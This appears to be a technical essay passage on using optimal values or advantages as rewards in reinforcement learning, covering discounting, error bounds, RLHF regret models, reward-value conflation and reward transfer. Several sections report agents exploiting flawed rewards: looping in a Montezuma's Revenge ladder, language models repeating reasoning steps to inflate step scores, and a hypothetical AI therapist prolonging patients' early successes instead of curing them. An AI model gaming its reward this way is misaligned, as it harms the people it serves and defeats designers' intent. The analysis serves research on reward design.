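*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the original preferences come from a reward and a fixed discount factor. It starts from seven axioms of rational choice over time and derives a form of utility in which the discount factor can vary with the state and action. The discount factor can exceed 1 at some steps, provided that the distant future eventually stops mattering.

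Pitis then asks how well an ordinary MDP can represent such preferences. For every discount factor γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward matches the optimal utilities of all states and actions. The earlier formula for turning scores into rewards gives this reward when the optimal utilities are used as the scores.

When γ = 0, the reward is the optimal utility, so substituting Q* for the reward is the special case in which the original preferences have a fixed discount factor.

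The match does not extend to other policies. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that jump down at different times, and the MDP has to match the best of these. At γ = 0.9, this requires a reward of −3 for each step along the high path and −2 for each step along the middle one. Staying on the high path forever is then worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, so the MDP ranks them in the reverse of their original order. Pitis shows that this reversal occurs at every fixed discount factor below 1.

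Pitis also gives a formula for the gap between a policy's value in the model and its true utility. If the true preferences have a fixed discount factor and the model's discount factor is 0, the formula reduces to the performance difference lemma. In general, the loss in true utility is a linear function of the losses in the model, but a smaller loss in the model doesn't guarantee a smaller true loss. Pitis considers this potentially serious because general-purpose agents may never find an optimal policy. Humans, the only general-purpose agents Pitis could point to in 2019, don't behave optimally.

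Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the conditions a preference order must satisfy for a reward to represent all of it. Besides the standard axioms of expected utility, they require that putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of preference between them by that step's discount factor. If the discount factor is 0, the agent must be indifferent between any two futures that begin with the same step, so no zero-discount reward can fully represent the preferences of someone who cares whether the agent collects the 4 after advancing.

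### How small errors grow

The same dropped terms make errors in a folded reward more costly than they appear. Suppose the designer overrates idling by 0.5 and gets every other Q* value right. Idling now has a reward of 3.74, which is more than the 3.6 for advancing, so the zero-discount agent idles every time. It stays in A forever and loses the entire 3.6. By the lemma, the loss is 0.36 at each step, which adds up to

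0.36 + 0.9 × 0.36 + 0.81 × 0.36 + … = 0.36 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.6

The damage from an error depends on whether it changes the agent's choice and on how often the agent repeats the mistake. Overrating idling by 0.3 has no effect, because advancing still ranks first. Overrating taking by 0.5 has no effect either, because the designer would have to overrate it by more than 2.6 to change the agent's choice. Even then, the agent would lose 2.6 only once, because taking ends the episode.

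Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound the loss in general. Suppose that an estimate Q̂ is within ε of Q* for every state and action. Let a be an optimal action in some state and b the action with the highest estimate. Then

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a) − ε ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2ε

At worst, the estimate for b is too high by ε and the estimate for a is too low by ε, so choosing b costs at most 2ε. Since this holds at every step, the performance difference lemma limits the total loss to

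2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

Singh and Yee prove the bound by looking at the state where the loss is largest. If that loss is L, the agent loses at most 2ε immediately and at most γL afterwards, so L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives the same result.

The discount factor in this bound is the designer's. The agent's discount factor of 0 does not reduce the loss, because the agent's mistakes still affect later states, which the designer cares about. The loss can reach 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, the corresponding limit is 2ε times the number of steps. This follows from the finite-horizon version of the lemma, which the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* sets as an exercise.

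With an error of 0.5, the bound in the two-state example is 10, well above the actual loss of 3.6. But the loss can equal the bound when the errors are smaller. If the designer overrates idling by 0.18 and underrates advancing by 0.18, both actions have a reward of 3.42. An agent that breaks the tie by idling loses 3.6, which is exactly the bound, 2 × 0.18 / 0.1. No smaller general bound is therefore possible at this discount factor.

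A designer who estimates V* and uses r(s, a) + γV̂(s′) as the reward has a slightly better guarantee. The error in V̂ is multiplied by γ, so the bound becomes 2γε / (1 − γ). If the designer's figures for the immediate rewards are also wrong by up to α, the bound is (2γε + 2α) / (1 − γ).

To use these bounds, the designer needs to know ε, which depends on the unknown optimal values. Singh and Yee suggest applying the Bellman equation to the estimate once and measuring the largest change, δ. The error ε is then at most δ / (1 − γ). This is easy to compute, but the bound on the loss then contains the horizon factor 1 / (1 − γ) twice. When the designer overrates idling by 0.5, applying the Bellman equation changes its value from 3.74 to 0.9 × 3.74 = 3.366. The change of 0.374 implies that ε is at most 3.74 and the loss at most about 75, although no policy in the example can lose more than 3.6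 from A.

Singh and Yee also warn that an agent with a small loss can still fail at its task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal fifty steps later, its discounted value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.005. An agent that never reaches the goal would therefore still meet a guarantee that it loses no more than 0.01.

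## What goes wrong when a folded reward is added up over time

Q* works as the reward for an agent with a discount factor of 0 because such an agent never adds rewards together. Suppose the designer of the two-state example switches the rewards to Q* but leaves the agent's discount factor at 0.9. Advancing and then collecting is now worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.2, while idling forever is worth 3.24 / (1 − 0.9) = 32.4, so the agent idles and never collects anything.

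Both totals count the same 4 more than once. An agent that follows the correct plan gets 3.6 for advancing, which is the discounted value of the 4 in B, and then gets the 4 as well. An idling agent gets credit at every step for a 4 that it could still collect but never does. In general, if an agent follows an optimal policy and receives Q* at every step, the expected value of its discounted total is that of

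r₀ + 2γr₁ + 3γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the original rewards. A reward that arrives after n steps is part of Q* at each of those steps and again when it arrives, so it counts n + 1 times.

Even a fairly low discount factor can cause this problem. With the same Q* rewards, idling beats the correct plan at any discount factor above about 0.35. The earlier formula for changing the discount factor avoids the problem because it adds to the reward only the future value that the agent's own discounting leaves out.

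### Adding a constant to the advantage

The optimal advantage A* avoids this problem only because its highest value in every state is 0. The table shows the effect of adding the same number to every entry of A* in the two-state example, with returns calculated from A at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Added to every entry | take | idle forever | advance, collect | Choice in A at 0.9 | Choice in A at 0 |
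|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −5.6 | −33.6 | −5.7 | take | advance |
| 0 | −2.6 | −3.6 | 0 | advance | advance |
| 0.5 | −2.1 | 1.4 | 0.95 | idle | advance |

A positive constant rewards the agent for every step before the episode ends, and a negative one penalises it. The far-sighted agent behaves correctly only if the constant lies between about −2.89 and 0.44. The constant never affects the greedy choice, because it changes the reward for every action in a state by the same amount.

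### Learning an advantage and mistaking it for a reward

A designer who computes A* from a known reward can make sure that its maximum is 0. This is harder when an algorithm learns the function from people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. The algorithm usually assumes that the probability of preferring one segment to another is

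σ(total reward in the first segment − total reward in the second)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a probability.

Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge segments by regret, which is how far the decisions in them fall short of optimal ones. Their model has the same form but replaces each reward with A*. They illustrate it with a grid in which every step has a reward of −1. Two segments, each two steps long, both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts indifference. But one segment moves away from the goal and has a regret of 4, while the other is optimal and has a regret of 0, so most people would presumably prefer it.

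In the two-state example, the usual model predicts that a person comparing one step of taking with one step of advancing will prefer taking 73% of the time, because taking gives a reward of 1 immediately. The regret model predicts that the person will prefer advancing 93% of the time. If people choose advancing 93% of the time, an algorithm that uses the usual model will estimate that the reward for advancing is 2.6 higher than for taking. This 2.6 is the difference in advantage, but the designer will treat it as a difference in reward.

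The choices don't determine the constant. If both segments have the same length, adding 0.5 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted probability unchanged.

A designer can have the agent act greedily on the learned function, or treat the function as a reward and find the policy with the highest long-run return. Both methods lead to the same optimal policies if the function's highest value in every state is 0, so Knox and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using gridworlds and simulated preferences that followed the regret model.

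They attribute the differences to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state, such as idling in A. If some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will repeat it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode to limit its losses. Treating the learned function as a reward should therefore hurt performance when some loop has a positive total but the agent ought to finish, or when every loop has a negative total but the agent ought to keep going.

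To test this, Knox and colleagues combined 90 small gridworlds with three dataset sizes (10, 100 and 1,000 preferences), two segment lengths and either noisy or noise-free preferences, which gave 1,080 runs. The two ways of using the function performed differently in 75 runs, and the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two runs, both methods were close to optimal.

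This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often the problem would arise elsewhere. The two methods performed equally well in 93% of the runs. The gridworlds had at most ten cells, and a third of them were designed so that the best policy was never to finish. The agents used a discount factor of 0.999 rather than 1 so that the calculations would converge.

One remedy is to subtract each state's highest learned value from all the values in that state. This removed every difference in performance in the 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policies if people's preferences do reflect total reward.

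They suggest including steps after the end of an episode, with a reward fixed at 0. In the two-state example, a two-step segment could then be taking followed by one step after the end. Its total advantage is 2.6 lower than that of advancing and collecting. Adding 0.5 to the ordinary steps, but not to the step after the end, widens the gap to 3.1 and raises the predicted preference for advancing and collecting from 93% to 96%. The data can therefore help determine the constant.

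In 30 larger gridworlds, these steps moved the highest learned values closer to 0, though not all the way. According to the main text and an appendix, agents that treated the learned function as a reward performed poorly without these steps, while greedy agents were largely unaffected. Two figure captions attribute the improvement to the greedy agents. The main text's account is more plausible, since adding a constant to all the values can't change a greedy choice.

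Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake does surprisingly little harm on average. The learned function can even help, because it gives the agent immediate feedback on whether an action was good. Q-learning was faster with it than with the true reward across 100 gridworlds. But acting greedily on it is simpler and doesn't depend on the total reward around loops.

Two later papers refine the regret model. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes the optimal advantage from negative regret, which it defines as Q^π(s, a) − V*(s) for the policy π that produced the behaviour. If an agent advances from A but always leaves B without collecting, the optimal advantage of advancing is 0, while its negative regret is 0 − 3.6 = −3.6. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) develops a regret-based method whose results don't change when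 the designer adds a constant to the reward.

### When people give the rewards directly

Earlier experiments had found a similar problem in agents trained by a person who watched them and pressed keys to reward or punish them. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that such projects used unusually low discount factors. With programmed rewards, researchers rarely go below 0.9, but projects with human trainers had used 0.75, 0.7 and even 0. Another project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of about 0.13.

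Knox and Stone traced this to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback, as 45 of 46 trainers did in two earlier datasets. The effect is like adding 0.5 to the advantages. It can create "positive circuits", loops with a positive total reward, which keep a far-sighted agent from reaching the goal.

They first tested this on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They took reward models learned from 19 trainers and had an agent maximise each at various discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. But the trainers had taught agents with a discount factor of 0, so they may have adapted their feedback to short-sighted learners.

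A second experiment removed this difficulty by having people train agents at the discount factor under test. The agents had to reach a goal in a grid of 30 cells, and 42 participants remained after exclusions. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents trained with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal five times than those trained with 0.9 or 1, but not significantly more likely than those trained with 0.7. Of the 42 learned reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit.

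Both tasks had a goal that ended the episode. Knox and Stone also tested a version of the grid task that never ended, in which the agent returned to the start each time it reached the goal. Low discount factors no longer had an advantage, and performance was similar at all discount factors below 1. In a task that never ends, a constant added to every reward benefits all policies equally, so the agent has no reason to avoid the goal.

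A high discount factor even had an advantage in this version. After training, the researchers blocked the usual route and checked whether successful agents could still reach the goal. Nine of the 19 agents with a discount factor of 0.99 could, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0 or 0.7. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned something about where the goal was, not just which steps their trainers liked.

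The evidence therefore favours low discount factors for human feedback in episodic tasks with a goal, but not in general. The small grid also let the agent update its estimates for every state many times per step, which isn't feasible in large problems. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm that mostly updated nearby states, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 did much worse, even in the task that never ended. They recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time and far-sighted learning for future research.

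### Mixing a little value into the reward

Returning the agent to the start makes a constant harmless, but it doesn't always solve double counting. Suppose the agent in the two-state example receives the Q* rewards from the original table and goes straight back to A after each episode. Repeating the correct plan is worth 7.2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 37.9, more than the 32.4 for idling. If the agent has to wait one step with no reward before returning to A, the correct plan is worth only 7.2 / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 26.6, so the agent idles again.

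*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how severe this can be, using an example with three states that never ends. The "common state" gives a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" gives −1, and the "terminal goal" gives a large reward M. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually spends a long time there. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, from which the agent returns to the common state.

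They judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting. The best policy is to always move, which earns an average of ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε), or about 1.12 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step.

Without discounting, the total reward can be infinite, so they define the value of a state by how much more than the average an optimal agent collects when it starts there. They say that a reward "conflates" reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

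(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1, the "degree of conflation". The table shows a degree of 20%, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | V* | Reward with 20% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 2.55 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

Staying at the instrumental goal now earns 2.55 per step, while always moving earns about 1.31 because the agent then spends most of its time in the common state. An agent that maximises the new reward therefore chooses the policy that is worst under the true reward. With these numbers, any degree above about 13% has this effect. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a degree of about 0.2% is enough.

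Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. The designer can fix any degree of conflation in advance, however small. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, any policy that maximises a reward with at least that much conflation earns a true average of −1.

Theorem 2 shows how learning from preferences can produce conflation. Suppose people compare single-transition segments that start from the same state, and they consider the value of the state each transition leads to, but the algorithm assumes that they consider only the rewards in the segments. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so only the rewards of the next states can account for the choices. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the algorithm learns V* plus a constant as the reward.

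Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state example. The learned reward leads to the worst policy for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²). At ε = 1/15 this threshold is about 1.08, so complete conflation causes the failure even when the terminal reward is modest.

As with the state rewards discussed earlier, V* still leads to the best policy if the agent cares only about the next state's reward. Such an agent leaves the common state for a chance at a reward of 16.8, and leaves the instrumental goal because 18.9 is higher still.

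Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They prove the effect of slight conflation only for their own example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real tasks, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

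Their main real example comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018 with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To complete a level, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The reward model gave high scores as the agent moved up, and the agent could repeat this step without limit, whereas completing the level ended the game.

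They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in therapy often start by resisting a compulsion for about a minute and then build up to longer periods. A system rewarded for these early successes might keep producing them instead of curing the patient, because a cure would end the rewards.

The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a possible remedy in which the algorithm assumes that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and learns separate functions for reward and value. But if even slightly conflating the two can cause severe failures, separating them imperfectly may not be enough.

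### Fine-tuning language models

Knox and colleagues use the regret model to reinterpret how companies trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies fitted a reward model to people's choices between individual responses, then trained the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. A conversation usually has several turns, but the training treated each response as a separate problem. If a whole response counts as one action, this amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns.

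Knox and colleagues call the decision to maximise only the next reward unexplained, because designers normally add up rewards over a sequential task. The regret model explains it by changing the interpretation of the reward model, with no change to the code. If people judge a response partly by where it will lead the conversation, the reward model approximates the optimal advantage, and picking the response with the highest score is the right way to use it.

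This interpretation depends on people considering later turns when they rate a response. If they rate only how good the response looks now, their ratings provide no information about the rest of the conversation, and training on them with a discount factor of zero would produce a short-sighted policy. The gridworld experiments can't show whether people consider later turns, because their simulated preferences were designed to follow the regret model.

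The zero discount applies between turns, not between the tokens (words or parts of words) within a response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that implementations usually set γ = 1 over tokens so that every token counts as part of the same action. This doesn't cause double counting, because the reward model gives one score to the whole response.

The description still fits ordinary preference training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) models the standard procedure as a contextual bandit, with no later steps. It is a poor fit for agents that use tools or complete tasks over many turns, which are now a major use of reinforcement learning. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), many methods for such agents reward the trajectory as a whole. *EPO* (2025) sets γ = 1 and gives a single reward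 of 0 or 1 at the final turn. Such a reward contains no folded value, so adding it up is harmless, but the agent has to work out which earlier turns deserve credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods that address this by evaluating individual turns.

Summing rewards has also caused problems in training that scores each step of a model's reasoning. These scores usually measure whether a step is correct, so they are not Q*, but a model can still accumulate them without solving the problem. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models learned to repeat steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so that the sum can't keep growing. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that adding up step scores made training collapse almost immediately, with some models writing only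 preliminary thoughts and never attempting a solution. Judging a solution by its lowest-scoring step instead gave results comparable to those from checking final answers, in about 30% as many training steps.

Some researchers now deliberately use a folded reward and avoid adding it up. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) train conversational agents by collecting complete conversations and fitting a model that estimates Q^π, the eventual return expected from each response under the current policy. They use this estimate as the reward for ordinary single-response training, then deploy the improved agent and repeat the process. In six negotiation environments, this outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn baselines.

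They prove that if the new policy's responses have at least as high an expected Q^π as the old policy's in every state, its long-run return is at least as high. With Q* as the reward, one round of perfect optimisation would produce an optimal policy, but estimating Q* would require searching for the best response at each later turn.

With Q^π, improvement can take several rounds. Suppose the agent in the two-state example takes in A and would leave B. Under this policy, advancing has an action value of 0, so the first round changes only the choice in B. In the second round, advancing is worth 3.6, so the agent learns to advance. This works only if the data includes visits to B, which the original policy never reaches from A. Jiang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest collecting data with a more exploratory policy, although estimating Q^π from another policy's behaviour is harder.

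## When the environment, the horizon or the agent's later behaviour changes

Q* packs several kinds of information into one number. In the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)

r describes what the designer wants, P describes how the world responds to actions, and γ sets how far ahead to look. The maximum assumes that the agent will act optimally from the next step onwards. In the original problem these are separate, so the designer can change one and leave the rest alone. A folded reward depends on all of them at once, and a change in any of them can leave it out of date.

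### Three changes to the two-state example

Each row of the table changes one thing in the two-state example. In every row, taking is worth 1 and the folded reward is the one the designer first computed.

| Change | Actual value of advancing | Folded reward for advancing | Best action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | 3.6 | advance |
| advancing leaves the agent in A | 0.9 | 3.6 | take |
| the designer's discount factor falls to 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | take |
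| the agent leaves B without collecting 80% of the time | 0.72 | 3.6 | take |

In the second row, the way to B is blocked. The original reward still describes the task correctly, and an agent that maximises it at γ = 0.9 takes the reward of 1. The zero-discount agent gets 3.6 each time it tries to advance, so it keeps trying and never earns any of the original reward.

When the discount factor falls to 0.2, the designer of the original problem only has to change γ. The zero-discount agent's own discount factor is already 0, so its designer has to recompute the folded reward of 3.6, which was calculated with the old value of 0.9. A smaller drop would not have changed the best action, since advancing is best at any discount factor above 1/4. A deadline can have the same effect as a lower discount factor. With one step left, an agent in A should take the reward of 1 because it has no time to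 collect anything in B. The folded reward does not account for the deadline unless the designer includes the remaining time in the state.

A designer who recorded the old transitions and discount factor can use the reverse formula to recover the original reward from Q*, then compute a new Q*. This doesn't work for A* because the highest advantage in every state is 0, so the formula subtracts nothing and returns A* unchanged.

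It also matters whether the designer rewards the action or its result. Suppose the designer waits to see the next state s′ and then gives a reward of r + 0.9V*(s′), using the old V*. When the way to B is blocked, advancing earns 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, which is less than before but still more than taking earns, because the old value of A was calculated when B was within reach. An agent that keeps the discount factor of 0.9 and receives V* as a shaping potential does better. The shaping theorem holds for any potential under any transitions, so an outdated potential can't change the optimal policy. Taking now gives −2.6, while pushing at the blocked way gives −0.36 at every step, a discounted total of −3.6, so the agent takes.

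### Rewards that survive new transitions

The same problem arises when a designer takes a reward learned from an expert in one environment and uses it in another. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls a learned reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transitions considered. The paper describes A* as heavily entangled, because the value it assigns to each action depends on what was optimal in the training environment.

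Their counterexample has a hub and two rooms. Going left from the hub leads to a good room, where the agent gets 1, and going right leads to a bad room, where it gets −1. From either room it returns to the hub. Moving the rewards one step earlier, to the choice between left and right, doesn't change the best policy. But if someone then swaps the rooms, the agent with the earlier rewards keeps going left and gets a true reward of −1 on every trip.

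Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about which rewards transfer. Both use the entropy bonus described earlier, which makes the optimal policy unique. The first theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state and produce the same policy in the training environment. It also assumes that a chain of links joins every pair of states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, so the learned reward works under all transitions.

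The second theorem is a converse, stating that a reward disentangled for all transitions must depend only on the state. This is too strong as stated, because the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and a potential-based bonus for the state the agent actually reaches is safe under any transitions. The theorem does hold for rewards on states and actions if the true reward depends only on the state. In an environment where every action leads to the same next state, such a true reward leaves the agent indifferent between actions, but a reward that varies with the action does not. This rules out Q* and A* as rewards that work in every environment.

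A folded reward can go out of date even if it depends only on the state. For example, V* makes the right policy optimal for an agent that cares only about the next state's reward, but it goes out of date in the same way as Q*. The first theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires the learned reward to reproduce the expert's policy at the expert's own discount factor.

Fu and colleagues tested these ideas with a method in which a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two harder to tell apart. Without restrictions, the network ends up representing A*, which mixes the reward with state values. They therefore split the network's output into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). In deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers V*, each up to a constant.

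They ran two transfer tasks with simulated robots. In a small maze, the wall moved so that the agent had to go round it on the right instead of the left. In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run and then had to manage with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

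| What the researchers transferred | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| a learned reward on states | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| a learned reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| a policy imitating the expert, with no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The learned reward on states and actions did little better than copying the expert's policy, and slightly worse in the maze. There it rewarded the agent for following the old path, which the wall now blocked. With the reward on states, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, although it scored less than half of what was achieved with the true reward. An older method failed at both tasks even with a reward on states, but it had not worked well in the original environments either.

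### Later results on transfer

Later work has mostly shown how much the first theorem depends on its assumptions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the condition on the transitions in terms of matrix rank. Skalse and Abate drop the restriction to rewards that depend only on the state, and prove that if the new transitions differ from the old ones in even one state, complete knowledge of the expert's policy can't guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies.

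Their result relies on shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose that advancing reaches B half the time and otherwise ends the episode. Adding 1,000 to the reward when the agent reaches B and subtracting 1,000 when it doesn't leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the expert's behaviour stays the same. If the probability of reaching B rises to 0.51, these changes add 20 to the expected reward for advancing. This is a worst case, like their earlier result on discount factors.

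Another approach is to watch the same expert in several environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that transfer to a broad range of transitions requires knowing the reward up to a constant. Two environments can be enough if they satisfy a rank condition and the observer knows the expert's policy exactly in both, but the condition isn't enough when demonstrations are limited. In their example, the true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. The expert's actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the expert acts nearly at random in both. A reward with the opposite sign explains this behaviour almost as well as the true one, and it makes the agent prefer the wrong state in an environment where actions matter. The paper replaces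 the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across these environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Environments outside the set have an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

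In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycling needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling did with 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. An expert who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all reachable states.

Villin and colleagues also tested learners that saw only one environment. After 100 demonstrations in randomly generated problems with 20 states, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. When the training set was unevenly diverse, this loss was 0.126 for the active learner and 0.244 for a learner that inferred a reward from a single environment. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment gave a loss of 0.200. A reward can therefore transfer less well than the policy it came from, even though people usually infer rewards because they expect them to transfer better. All of these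 problems were small enough to solve exactly.

### What the agent will do next

A folded reward can also go out of date when the world stays the same and the agent's own behaviour differs from what the designer assumed. If the agent's policy π leaves B without collecting with probability p, then

Q^π(A, advance) = 0.9 × 4(1 − p) = 3.6(1 − p)

This is below 1 when p exceeds 1 − 1/3.6, or about 0.72. An agent that blunders more often than that should take the reward of 1, although advancing still has the higher Q* value.

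Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best next action. SARSA replaces the maximum in that update with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The usual example of the difference is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. To keep exploring, the agent picks a random action one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and the random actions sometimes send the agent over the cliff. SARSA's estimates include those falls, so it learns a longer path further from the edge and earns more reward during training. If the agent gradually stops exploring, the path along the edge becomes the better one.

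The two-state example becomes a small cliff-walking problem if leaving B gives a reward of −40. Suppose the agent acts at random 20% of the time in B and so leaves 10% of the time. B is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 40 = −0.4. Q-learning still values advancing at 3.6, but SARSA values it at −0.36 and learns to take the reward of 1 instead.

The designer could use Q^π instead of Q* in the reward, but Q^π goes out of date whenever the agent learns something. An agent that leaves B 80% of the time gets 0.72 for advancing, so it takes instead. If practice in B later cuts its mistakes to 10%, advancing becomes worth 3.24, but the reward stays at 0.72 until the designer estimates it again. Jiang and colleagues' method for conversational agents avoids this by fitting new estimates in every round. With Q*, the agent goes to B, where it can learn to collect the 4, but it does worse than it could until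 it has learned.

With the original reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the designer doesn't have to predict any of this. A far-sighted agent that learns from its own experience, using an algorithm such as SARSA, learns the value of advancing given how it behaves afterwards.

### Environments that respond to the policy

In an MDP, the agent's policy affects the outcome only through the actions it produces. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments that also respond directly to the policy. Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. If a company then sells many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in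 front of these cars. The same careful manoeuvre is then worth less because the policy has changed.

Bell and colleagues name these environments after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take just an opaque box, or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more, but agents who take only the opaque box usually end up richer. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the principles of dominance and of maximising expected utility.

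In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, including the probability p of taking one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5.

| p | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Expected reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The best policy is always to take one box, yet taking both is worth 5 more in every row. The Bellman optimality equation fails because the optimal policy earns 10, while the best action value under that policy is 15. The action values also depend on the policy, so there is no single Q* to use as a reward. If the designer uses the action values from the last row as the reward, the zero-discount agent gets 10 for one box and 15 for both. It takes both, the predictor anticipates this, and the agent's true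 reward is 5. The failure has nothing to do with looking ahead, because the problem has only one decision and a discount factor of 0.

Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available to an agent with that policy. In any environment, using a policy's own action values as the reward makes that policy optimal at a discount factor of 0 exactly when the policy is ratifiable. Using Q* as the reward works in an MDP because optimal policies there are always ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

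A designer who knows the best policy can still reward it directly. If the reward is 10 for taking one box and 5 for taking both, the agent takes one box. These numbers are the expected rewards of the two deterministic policies. They can't be the action values of any policy, because under every policy the action value of taking both boxes is 5 higher than that of taking one.

Even this fails when the best policy is random. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and gets a reward of 10 if it avoids Death. Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average. Both actions are then worth 5, so every policy is optimal in the folded problem, including one that always chooses the same city and earns nothing.

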